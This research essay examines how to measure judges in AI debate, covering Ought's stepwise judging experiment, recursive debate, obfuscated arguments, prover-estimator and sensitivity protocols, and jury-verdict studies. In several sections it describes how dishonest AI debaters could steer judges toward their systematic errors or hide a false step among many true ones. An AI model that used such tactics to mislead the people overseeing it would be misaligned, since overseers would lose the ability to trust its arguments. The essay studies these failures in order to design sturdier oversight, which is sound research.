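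A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, picking the settings for each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The depth-0 results show how this can make judges look better than they are. Those judges had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Yet with the fitted settings their precision is perfect, because they accept only two claims, both true. Their accuracy is 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

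Ought also reports results for other settings at depth 2.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 0.69 therefore depends on a favourable choice, and other choices give 0.55 to 0.67. Even without that problem, a sample of 49 trees would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The researchers say their results don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1.

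The settings that worked best at depth 2 were very strict. The 1st percentile of a handful of estimates is close to the lowest one, so a single sceptical judge could cause a step, and with it the whole tree, to be rejected. Nearly all of the roughly 32 judgments in each tree had to be above 23%. This strictness probably helped because the judges were trusting. Their average estimates were mostly above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of percentile mattered a lot.

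Some evidence that depends less on the fitting suggests that judges could tell good arguments from bad ones, and could sometimes find the weak step in a bad one. The researchers took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step and found a step rated below 25% in nine trees with false root claims, but in only one with a true root claim.

The middle row of the second table can also be compared, very roughly, with the earlier arithmetic. If every step in the trees for true claims was valid, each tree for a false claim had one bad step, and the rulings were independent, the acceptance rates would imply that valid steps passed about 85% of the time and bad steps about 55%. The gap between these rates is much narrower than in the worked example, which used 90% and 30%.

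### Why the judges went wrong

To study the errors, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They list nine false claims that passed, although the precision of 0.60 at this setting implies eight. The judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine. Eight also had steps that were too complex, and most trees had more than one problem.

One root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and expressed excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, and the reviewer actually welcomed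 the film's artistic treatment of history. Together, though, the subclaims seem to support the root claim, and the judges missed the gap.

The second expert couldn't point it out either, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and missing evidence can't be quoted. In an ordinary debate, the opponent could have explained the flaw in a sentence. Some of the errors may therefore come from this experiment's rules rather than from stepwise judging in general. The researchers propose letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals.

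Other errors came from quotations taken out of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The full review made clear that they were adults. One, for example, was a college graduate. But these clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters, and the rebuttals for a step could contain only 200 characters. A judge who saw only the quotations could reasonably believe the false claim.

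The same setting rejected twelve true claims. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may show that a film is good by describing its scenes over a whole paragraph, without saying so in any one sentence. Expert mistakes contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, such as an ambiguous claim or an unnecessarily specific subclaim. Under the weakest-link rule, one badly written subclaim can cause the rejection of an argument that would otherwise have passed.

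### What the experiment leaves open

The trees may not be typical of arguments in general. For each tree, the same expert wrote the root claim and the argument for it, and chose a claim that suited a depth-2 tree. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study. They may also have argued less well for false claims than for true ones, which would have made the judges seem better at telling the two apart. An AI debater in training would have a strong incentive to argue well for a false claim.

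The separation between judges wasn't perfect either. There were too few participants, so many judged more than one step of the same tree. The researchers asked participants whether they had already seen relevant information and excluded their answers if so. Judges of a root claim could also see up to 600 characters of text at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1, so any advantage of depth 2 could partly come from having more to read.

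No judge saw a whole depth-2 tree at once. Depth-1 judges saw their whole tree, but it was shorter and had no subclaims. So the comparison between depths shows what happens when an argument has more levels, but not how judging an argument in steps differs from judging the same argument whole. A single reader of the full tree might have noticed that the evidence about the Chinese film didn't fit the root claim, or might have been more easily persuaded by it.

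Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. The closest later work checks claims automatically and doesn't test human judges. *ToE* uses a trained network to pass scores up a tree of subclaims. *ART* (2026) builds a tree of supporting and attacking arguments, then has a language model pick the more persuasive argument in each pair, which may not be the true one. A direct test would randomly assign people either to judge single steps or to read the whole tree. Both groups would have the same evidence available, and the rule for combining the step judgments would be fixed in advance.

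## Recursive debate and errors on subclaims

In Ought's experiment, people ruled on every step of an argument and a fixed rule combined their rulings, whereas in recursive debate the judge makes a single ruling. The debaters split the disputed claim into subclaims, pick one to argue about, and split that one in turn, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle, and whoever is right about the last subclaim wins the debate.

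Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large code change. A second system reviews it and objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can quickly check which version is in use without understanding the rest of the code.

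Recursive debate can save the judge a lot of work. If every claim splits into five subclaims and the debate goes four levels deep, the full tree ends in 625 subclaims, but the judge rules on only one of them.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of recursive debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could mislead with subclaims that were all true, leaving the opponent no false one to dispute. They therefore let the opponent dispute whether the subclaims in a round support the answer. The experts who wrote rebuttals for Ought could not do this when the evidence for a step was missing.

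### The debaters choose what the judge decides

A judge's average accuracy on subclaims can be a poor guide to how accurate its verdicts will be in a recursive debate. Experimenters measure that average over many subclaims, chosen without regard to how the judge will rule, but debaters steer towards the one subclaim on which they expect the judge to side with them.

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of subclaims and consistently wrong about the other 5%, and an honest debater's argument rests on 20 true subclaims. If the opponent challenges one at random, the judge upholds it 95% of the time. But if the opponent knows which true subclaims this judge rejects, the honest debater wins only if the judge would accept all 20. The chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

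Dishonest debaters benefit in the same way. If any one of 20 false subclaims would support the wrong answer, there is a 64% chance that the judge believes at least one of them. Training reinforces whatever arguments win, so debaters can exploit the judge's weaknesses without understanding them.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. Their argument assumes that human rulings reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach a human. A good score on an ordinary sample of questions wouldn't establish this. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind.

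### Irving's model of a judge with unknown errors

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving considers how debate could work despite a judge's systematic errors. He treats the rules of the debate as a procedure, *M*, that puts questions to a human, *H*, and asks what would make the result, *M*(*H*), safe. The procedure can handle random errors by asking enough questions, but to handle systematic errors it has to reach the answer through questions that the human gets right. Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

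His proposed rule gives one debater, the challenger, a limited power to overrule the judge. The challenger picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the judge answers one of these questions during the debate, the challenger may replace the answer. If the judge's errors favour a false claim, the challenger can pick exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater can win only with an argument that holds up under every possible set of errors of that size.

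This protects against false claims but may also defeat true ones. If the case against the weld rests on the judge's reading of one scan, the challenger can overrule that reading. More evidence may not help, because the challenger could overrule the judge's answer to every question about the bridge, and those questions are a tiny share of all the questions people ask. A commenter on the post raised this problem using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running.

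In choosing μ, Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters put to them. Because debaters can steer towards questions the judge gets wrong, a low error rate on normal questions doesn't guarantee a low one in debates. Researchers can observe the debaters' questions, but they would still have to assume that the judge gets nearly all of them right.

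The challenger also can't list every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger at the start and, starting fresh from that copy for each question, asking whether it would overrule the judge. Researchers could test the copy on questions sampled from μ to check that it doesn't overrule too often. Irving acknowledges that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

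Another objection in the comments is that nobody could measure ε, since debate is meant for questions without known answers. One reply is that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers to compare with the judge's. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. This second method sets a tolerance for error but doesn't show that the judge stays within it.

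Comparing a judge's rulings with those of experts is a form of claim-level measurement. If experts overturned 20 of a judge's 1,000 rulings, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The estimate would not count any mistakes that the experts share with the judge, and it would apply only to questions like those in the sample.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

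Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few subclaims are false and neither debater knows which. They call this an obfuscated argument, and it would be a problem even if the judge never made a mistake.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which one, it could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and nobody knows how to do that.

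A dishonest debater can use simple logic to hide a flaw. Suppose *F* is false, and *A* is a statement that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater claims *A* and "either *A* is false or *F* is true", which together imply *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the second is false if *A* is true and the first is false if *A* is false. With slightly different formulas, the debater can keep splitting the claims in two while keeping exactly one statement false, which gives 1,024 statements after ten rounds.

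If one of 1,024 subclaims is false, a judge who accepted them all would be 99.9% accurate on subclaims but wrong about the conclusion. In a recursive debate, even a judge who could recognise every false statement on sight would do no better, because the debate reaches only one of the subclaims.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust the trick with RSA-2048 because it looks so unlike an honest proof. Their physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments resembled honest ones. Two honest arguments they wrote for comparison already had about 30 parts each when less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a small piece.

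An experienced physicist may sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to explain why to a layperson. A few physics problems can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Even so, Barnes and Christiano would trust any long argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw, either because it has few enough parts or because its conclusion fails only when many of them are false.

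### Betting on subclaims

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but this gives up the efficiency of recursive debate. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed an alternative called prover-estimator debate, in which the two debaters have different jobs. A larger team corrected the proposal in July 2026.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
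2. The prover splits the answer into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the estimator gives probabilities for its parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than before, the prover gains points for having called the direction correctly and loses points for having called it wrongly.
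5. After the last split, the judge rules on one small piece, and the prover wins or loses points according to the gap between the ruling and the estimator's probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the argument without finding the flaw by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover's best option is to pick one and say that 90% is too low. If the judge rules on it straight away, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so its average gain is zero.

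But a dishonest estimator could use the same probabilities against ten true subclaims. It would give the correct conclusion a probability of zero, and the prover could gain only 0.1 by challenging any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ.

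When a conclusion depends on all ten subclaims being true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can overturn it every time. An argument based on counting evidence can be much more stable. If 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong before the majority disappears, and ρ is about 4. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator wins back the points it lost earlier. The 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The revised version uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

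If an argument has a stable split, an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim can expect a positive reward. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that makes lying less rewarding on average. The protocol rejects true arguments that have no stable split, which makes debate less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false answers.

The protocol has considerable practical limits. The estimator has to consider every combination of answers to *q* subclaims, and the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee against lying holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can fail on particular ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the judge's final ruling as the truth in their proofs, and leave systematic human error to later protocols.

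Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the protocol on reading-comprehension questions. Both debaters started as copies of the very small language model Llama-3.2-1B, and larger models ruled on the final pieces. Training did not produce truthful arguments. The debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that the models' small size is not the only cause. However, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. Guan and Hou also trained it directly on labels for the subclaims, whereas in the original protocol it learns only from the points won and lost. The result is a warning about putting the theory into practice, but only weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

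### Checking the subclaims that matter most

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that works for the same stable arguments. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving higher probability to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there.

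To find these probabilities, the challenger gives each subclaim a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. If reversing the answers to a set of subclaims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The challenger chooses the weights with the smallest total that meets this condition. That total is ρ, the same number as in the definition of stability, and the challenger picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ.

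Suppose both sides agree that the weld was at fault if the scan is genuine and at least two of three engineers found the hollow large enough to matter. The prover claims that the scan is genuine and that all three engineers found the hollow large enough.

| Subclaim | Weight | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| The scan is genuine. | 1 | 40% |
| The first engineer found the hollow large enough. | 0.5 | 20% |
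| The second engineer found the hollow large enough. | 0.5 | 20% |
| The third engineer found the hollow large enough. | 0.5 | 20% |

The scan gets a weight of 1 because it could change the conclusion by itself, while two engineers would be needed to change it. If the conclusion is false, the prover must have lied about the scan or about at least two engineers. The challenger therefore has at least a 40% chance of picking a lie, even without knowing which subclaims are false.

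With *d* levels of splitting, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. If every claim depends on a majority of 99 studies, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4, and three levels give a chance of about 1 in 64. Running the debate about 190 times would then give a 95% chance of catching the lie, while the full tree has about 970,000 final pieces. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported a claim, a single false study among them could overturn it, and the challenger might have to check all 50.

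Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for every individual question, and the challenger can use the same strategy against any prover. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can handle these arguments with substantially fewer checks.

They too treat the judge's rulings as correct, which becomes a problem when debates are repeated. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true pieces at random, an honest prover has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Allowing the prover a few losses would help, but it would then take roughly 800 debates to distinguish an honest prover, who would lose 1% of them, from a liar, who would lose about 2.5%.

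Systematic errors would be worse, since a dishonest challenger could ignore the prescribed probabilities and choose pieces that the judge gets wrong. A program could make the random choice instead of the challenger, because the probabilities depend only on the structure of the argument. The prover would still decide how to split the claim.

An opponent may be unnecessary if the argument is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a checker can verify a single system's work with a limited number of spot checks if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This should reduce random errors but not shared ones.

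### Weighting and choosing test subclaims

These protocols suggest that experimenters measuring a judge should give more weight to the subclaims the verdict depends on, and should let someone search for subclaims that the judge gets wrong.

We can add the false story about the welder's certificate as a fifth subclaim and suppose that the four about the weld are all true. The agreed rule ignores the certificate, so the story has zero weight. One judge believes the story and wrongly doubts one engineer, but still reaches the correct conclusion with three of the five subclaims right. Another judge is wrong only about the scan and gets four right, but reaches the wrong conclusion. If each subclaim counts in proportion to its weight, the first judge scores 80% and the second 60%.

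The unweighted results are still worth reporting, because the mistake about the certificate could reveal a bias that decides some other debate. Weights also require an agreed rule for getting from the subclaims to the conclusion, which ordinary debates rarely have. With a language model as judge, an experimenter could estimate the weights by reversing some of its rulings and asking for the verdict again. The experimenter would need to reverse rulings in groups as well as one at a time, since changing one engineer's finding would make no difference here.

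To test a judge under adversarial selection, an experimenter could show a debater the judge's rulings on one set of labelled subclaims, then have the debater pick subclaims from a new set that it expects the judge to get wrong. A judge might be 95% accurate on a random sample of the new set but only 60% accurate on the debater's picks. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false subclaims would help, because rejecting true subclaims lets a challenger defeat honest arguments, while accepting false ones helps a liar.

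An easier test is to ask the judge again about the subclaims it got wrong, in a new session and with slightly different wording. If its errors were random and affected 5% of rulings, it should judge about 95% of these subclaims correctly the second time. If they were systematic, it would get most of them wrong again. This test finds only weaknesses that the original subclaims exposed, whereas a debater in training could find new ones. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the adversarial test as the debaters improved.

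## Cost, validity and interpretability compared

An experimenter with a fixed budget can ask many judges for one verdict each, or ask fewer judges about every subclaim in a debate. Suppose there are 50 debates with eight subclaims each. The table allows 15 minutes per verdict, which is the time Liu and colleagues gave each participant in their study of detective stories to learn the task, judge one debate and answer some questions. It also assumes that a judge who has read the debate needs another 30 seconds per subclaim, and that someone who sees only a subclaim and its evidence needs one minute.

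| | Verdict only | Subclaims rated after reading the whole debate | Subclaims rated in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 50 verdicts | 400 ratings and 50 verdicts | 400 ratings |
| Ground truth labels | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Judge time | 12.5 hours | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| Main threat to validity | Judges can be right for the wrong reasons | The ratings and the verdict can influence each other | Judges lack context they would have in a real debate |
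| What the experimenter learns from an error | The judge chose the wrong side | Which subclaims the judge got wrong | Which subclaims the judges got wrong, and which of them decided the combined verdict |

### Judgments, labels and judge time

A judge who has just read a debate can rate its subclaims cheaply. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. At that rate, each extra rating costs 15 cents, and all eight together cost $1.20.

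Isolated ratings seem to take even less work for each judge, because nobody reads the whole debate, but each step needs several judges because people make mistakes. Ought's 49 depth-1 trees about film reviews, with one step each, took 344 judgments, or about 7 per tree. The depth-2 trees took 1,552, or about 32 per tree. Each step received about seven judgments at both depths, so nearly all of the increase came from splitting the arguments into more steps. The additional judgments did not clearly improve accuracy.

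However, counting judgments overstates the work involved, because each one required little reading. By a rough calculation from Ought's text limits, all the judges of a depth-2 tree together read at most 14,000 characters of argument, whereas seven people reading a 5,000-character review in full would have read 35,000.

Labeling can take longer than judging. A detective story names its culprit, so the verdict needs no extra labeling work, but somebody has to research each subclaim. If two experts spend five minutes each on all 400 subclaims, they need 67 hours, about four times as long as the judges need. But the experimenter can reuse the labels. If 20 people judge each debate, the same 400 labels are enough to score 8,000 ratings.

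When the judges are language models, labels account for almost all of the cost. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists judge models costing from $0 to $30 per million input tokens. If a model rereads a 1,500-token debate for each of the debate's eight subclaims, the input costs 36 cents per debate at the highest price, or $18 for all 50 debates.

The money could also go towards better verdicts. Carro and colleagues put people who had judged the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. These groups chose correctly 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Longer debates may be a worse use of the money. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) had language models argue for competing answers before a model judge. Their one-round version used about 3,050 tokens per evaluation and matched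 human preferences 85.1% of the time on one benchmark, while the version with several rounds used about 4,650 tokens and reached 86.3%.

Rating every claim also gives up much of the efficiency that debate has in theory. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a transcript that a judge must read. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out every step of a computation and the opponent points to one step as wrong. The judge reads the step's number, claimed result and two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The result assumes that the opponent can find the error and that the judge checks it correctly. Claim-level scoring would test the second assumption, but a developer would probably use it on a sample of debates rather than every debate used in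 training.

### Why 400 ratings are worth fewer than 400

A judge who misunderstands a debate is likely to get several of its subclaims wrong. Let *n* be the number of debates, *m* the number of subclaims in each, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same debate. The number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise estimate of accuracy is:

effective sample size = *nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

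With 50 debates, eight subclaims per debate and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same debate, the effective sample size is 400/3.1, or about 129 ratings. For a judge who is 80% accurate, this correlation means that when one rating is wrong, the chance that another in the same debate is also wrong rises from 20% to 44%.

| Correlation within a debate | Effective number of ratings | Margin of error for an accuracy of 80% |
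|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.1 | 235 | ±5.1 points |
| 0.3 | 129 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.6 | 77 | ±8.9 points |
| 1 | 50 | ±11.1 points |

Splitting each debate into more subclaims soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.3, 16 subclaims per debate would raise the effective number from 129 to only 145, and no number of subclaims could raise it above 167. Doubling the number of debates instead would take the same number of labels and raise it to 258, so it is usually better to label more debates than more subclaims per debate.

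The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured this correlation in AI debates. Ought published its full dataset, so someone could estimate the correlation for the film reviews. Part of the correlation comes from having one person rate the whole debate, and giving each subclaim to a different judge would remove that part. The analysis has to account for the rest. Carro and colleagues faced the same problem when people discussed a debate in a group before deciding, and used statistical tests that treat each group as a cluster.

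The correlation can also help. Suppose the experimenter tests whether jargon makes claims more believable by adding it to half of the subclaims in every debate. A judge confused by the whole debate will do badly on both halves, so the confusion cancels out of the comparison. If jargon has the same effect in every debate, the 400 ratings give as precise a comparison as about 400/(1 − 0.3), or 571, independent ones.

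In both cases, the effective number applies only to questions about claims. The experimenter still has 50 verdicts, and collecting more subclaim ratings doesn't make the estimate of verdict accuracy more precise.

### How rating claims can change a verdict

Having to rate every claim may make judges read more carefully, or make them miss how the argument fits together. Either effect could change the verdict the experimenter wants to explain.

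Legal scholars have debated a similar choice between two kinds of jury verdict. In a general verdict the jury says only who wins, while in a special verdict it answers a list of factual questions and the court works out the result. American courts usually prefer general verdicts in criminal trials. Sood, in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* (2021), describes an appeals court's fear that taking jurors through a case step by step could push them into a conviction. Sood found only one published experiment on verdict formats.

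Wiggins and Breckler (1990) showed people a mock civil trial. Those who answered specific questions held the defendant liable about as often as those who gave a general verdict, but awarded more compensation. *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* (Nepveu, 2003) reports that the researchers suspected the jurors could easily see how each answer would affect the outcome. A debate judge could likewise choose a winner first and then rate the subclaims to match.

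*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) reports a different result for a similar case. A maid sued her former employer for defamation because he had told a potential employer that he suspected her of theft. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary and followed one of four procedures. Three groups gave a general verdict, either alone, after writing their reasons, or before writing them. The fourth group gave a special verdict by answering four yes-or-no questions, and the maid won only if all four answers were in her favor.

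People in the special-verdict group were much less likely to find for the maid than those in the other groups. Only 49% of them answered the third question, about malice, in her favour, so at most 49% can have found for her. The overall figures imply that at least 72% of the other participants did. Writing reasons before or after the verdict made no clear difference. In a second experiment, 49 mock juries heard a longer version of the case and deliberated, and special verdicts again favoured the defendant.

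The difference may come from the rule for combining the answers rather than from the questions changing people's minds. Someone who doubted the malice but thought the maid deserved to win could find for her in a general verdict, while in the special-verdict group that doubt was enough to make her lose. There was also no correct verdict to compare with, so the experiments can't show which procedure was more accurate.

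The same article describes later experiments by Sood that separate these explanations better, because each participant gave their own verdict. In the first, people who had answered a series of questions acquitted the defendant more often than people who had not, the opposite of what the appeals court feared. In the second, about a mercy killing, the questions affected verdicts when the defendant was Christian but not when he was Muslim. So itemised questions can change verdicts, and by different amounts for different defendants, which means an experimenter who uses them to study bias could also change that bias.

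Itemised judgment may also involve a different way of thinking. Pennington and Hastie had mock jurors evaluate evidence either item by item or all at once at the end of a case. Jurors who judged at the end behaved as if they had built a story that explained the evidence, while those who judged after each block of evidence behaved as if they were adjusting a running estimate. This is a reason not to stop a debate after each claim to ask for a rating. It applies less directly to judges who read the whole debate first, because they have already had a chance to form a story.

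Asking for the verdict first keeps the ratings from influencing it, but may distort the ratings. *Diverging Decisions?* reviews research on coherence-based reasoning, in which people's views of the facts shift to support the conclusion they favour. A judge who has just blamed the weld for the crack in the bridge may become surer that the welder held no certificate. Putting the ratings first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In another study the article cites, mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit their existing leaning, even after being warned not to.

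Questions about manipulation have the same drawback. Liu and colleagues waited until the judge had given a verdict before asking whether a debater had argued in a biased way, because asking earlier could have prompted the judge to look for bias. Zaman's design shows judges warnings before the verdict, so its verdicts would come from judges who had already received help.

### What isolation removes

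Judges who see only one subclaim can't favour the side that seems to be winning, because they don't know which side that is. But they also don't see the debater's other arguments, so they may miss information they need.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem. They imagine a debate of 100 statements that a person can read only three at a time. In theory, this judge can settle problems as hard as those that a judge who reads everything can settle, but they expect that people would find judging this way less natural and might make more mistakes.

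Suppose a debater says that old welds cannot fail and, much later in the debate, the opponent names one that did. Someone who sees only the claim has to guess whether it is true.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measurement is for. If the judge will read whole debates during training, isolated ratings measure performance on a task the judge will never do, and could make the judge look better or worse. If the developer plans to have people judge single steps, as Ought did, isolated ratings are the right measure and ratings from a full transcript would be misleading.

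### Finding the errors that mattered

Verdict scoring can help indicate which verdicts to trust if judges also report their confidence. Of the judges Carro and colleagues asked after a debate, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. Asking for confidence adds one question, but it doesn't show why a judge was wrong.

Claim ratings show which subclaims a judge got wrong, but not whether those mistakes caused a wrong verdict. The judge may have thought those subclaims unimportant, or may have accepted a false one because it supported the side they had already chosen. Even if judges with more wrong ratings also gave more wrong verdicts, careless reading could be the cause of both.

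Reading transcripts also can't confirm what caused a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of judges' mistakes in debates between people. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after switching sides. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. These are plausible causes, but the verdict might have been the same with another round or the missing material. To find out, the researchers would have had to add them and ask the judge again.

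The same applies to subclaims. Let *P*₀ be the share of judges who reach the correct verdict in the original debate, and *P*ᵢ the share who do so when the experimenter changes only subclaim *i*. The effect of that subclaim is:

Δᵢ = *P*ᵢ − *P*₀

An experimenter should assign new judges at random to the version with the original subclaim or the one with the corrected subclaim, rather than ask the same person about both. People remember their first answer and may want to stay consistent, or may take the correction as a hint that they were wrong. A language model can judge both versions in separate sessions, but its verdicts may vary between identical sessions, so it should judge each version several times.

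The experimenter also has to choose between removing a false subclaim and correcting it. If the story about the welder's certificate is removed from the transcript, any change in the verdicts shows how much the story mattered. If the experimenter instead adds a note that the certificate exists, judges also learn that the debater said something false and may stop trusting the scan. Suppose 60% of judges favour the weld in the original debate, 55% without the story and 40% with the correction. Removing the story lowers support for the weld debater by 5 percentage points, and exposing the falsehood lowers it by another 15. Removing a subclaim may also require editing the opponent's replies, if they mention it.

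Removing subclaims one at a time to test their effect is expensive with human judges. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% takes about 290 judges per version. Testing eight subclaims requires nine versions, including the original, so a single debate would need about 2,600 judges and $11,700 in pay at the rate Liu and colleagues used. The test would still miss cases where two false subclaims are each enough to persuade the judge, because removing only one would change nothing. Researchers can reduce the cost by using claim ratings to choose which subclaims, or which pairs, to test first.

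When a fixed rule combines isolated ratings, it is much easier to trace what caused the verdict, but this explains only the rule's verdict. A person who read the whole debate might have chosen the same winner for other reasons.

### A four-way comparison

To compare the methods directly, an experimenter could take the same 50 debates and randomly assign judges to four groups.

1. **Verdict only:** each judge reads a debate and picks the winner.
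2. **Claims first:** each judge reads a debate, rates every subclaim and inference step, and then picks the winner.
3. **Isolated claims:** each judge sees single subclaims or inference steps with their evidence, all from different debates. A rule chosen in advance combines the ratings and picks the winner.
4. **Verdict first:** each judge reads a debate, picks the winner and then rates every subclaim and inference step.

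In the groups that read whole debates, each person should judge only one debate, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, because someone who had already rated claims in one debate might look for claims in the next. The verdict-first judges also shouldn't know that they will be asked to rate claims. Their verdicts should then differ from those of the verdict-only group only by chance, so a clear difference would suggest a problem with the experiment.

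The main outcomes are verdict accuracy, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) for the ratings, and the time each judge takes. The experimenter should also measure how much more readily judges accept subclaims from the side they chose than equally true or false subclaims from the other side. Some difference is normal, because people choose the side whose claims they believe. If the difference is larger when judges give their verdict before rating the subclaims, the verdict is probably influencing the ratings.

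| Comparison | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts: claims first against verdict only | Claims first is more accurate | Rating claims helps judges, so their ratings may not describe people who only give verdicts |
| | Claims first is less accurate | Rating claims interferes with judging the debate |
| | Similar verdicts in each debate | The ratings are a reasonable guide to what ordinary judges believe |
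| Ratings: verdict first against claims first | The lean is larger with the verdict first | Judges adjust their ratings to fit their verdict |
| Ratings: isolated claims against claims first | d′ is higher in isolation | The rest of the debate misleads judges about single claims |
| | d′ is lower in isolation | Judges need the missing context |
| The rule, applied to claims-first ratings, against the same judges' own verdicts | The rule is more accurate | Judges assess claims better than they weigh them |
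| | The judges are more accurate | They use something that the ratings or the rule leave out |

The last comparison separates the two explanations that were confounded in the special verdicts. If the winners under the rule differ from those the judges chose, the act of rating can't be the cause, because the same people gave both the ratings and the verdicts.

Basic pay would come to about $5,300 with 290 judges in each group that reads whole debates and 290 ratings per subclaim in the isolated group. That excludes expert labels, recruitment fees and people whose answers are unusable. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to end up with 507. Even at this size, a finding of no difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The experimenter could try the design on language models first, though the results might not carry over to people.

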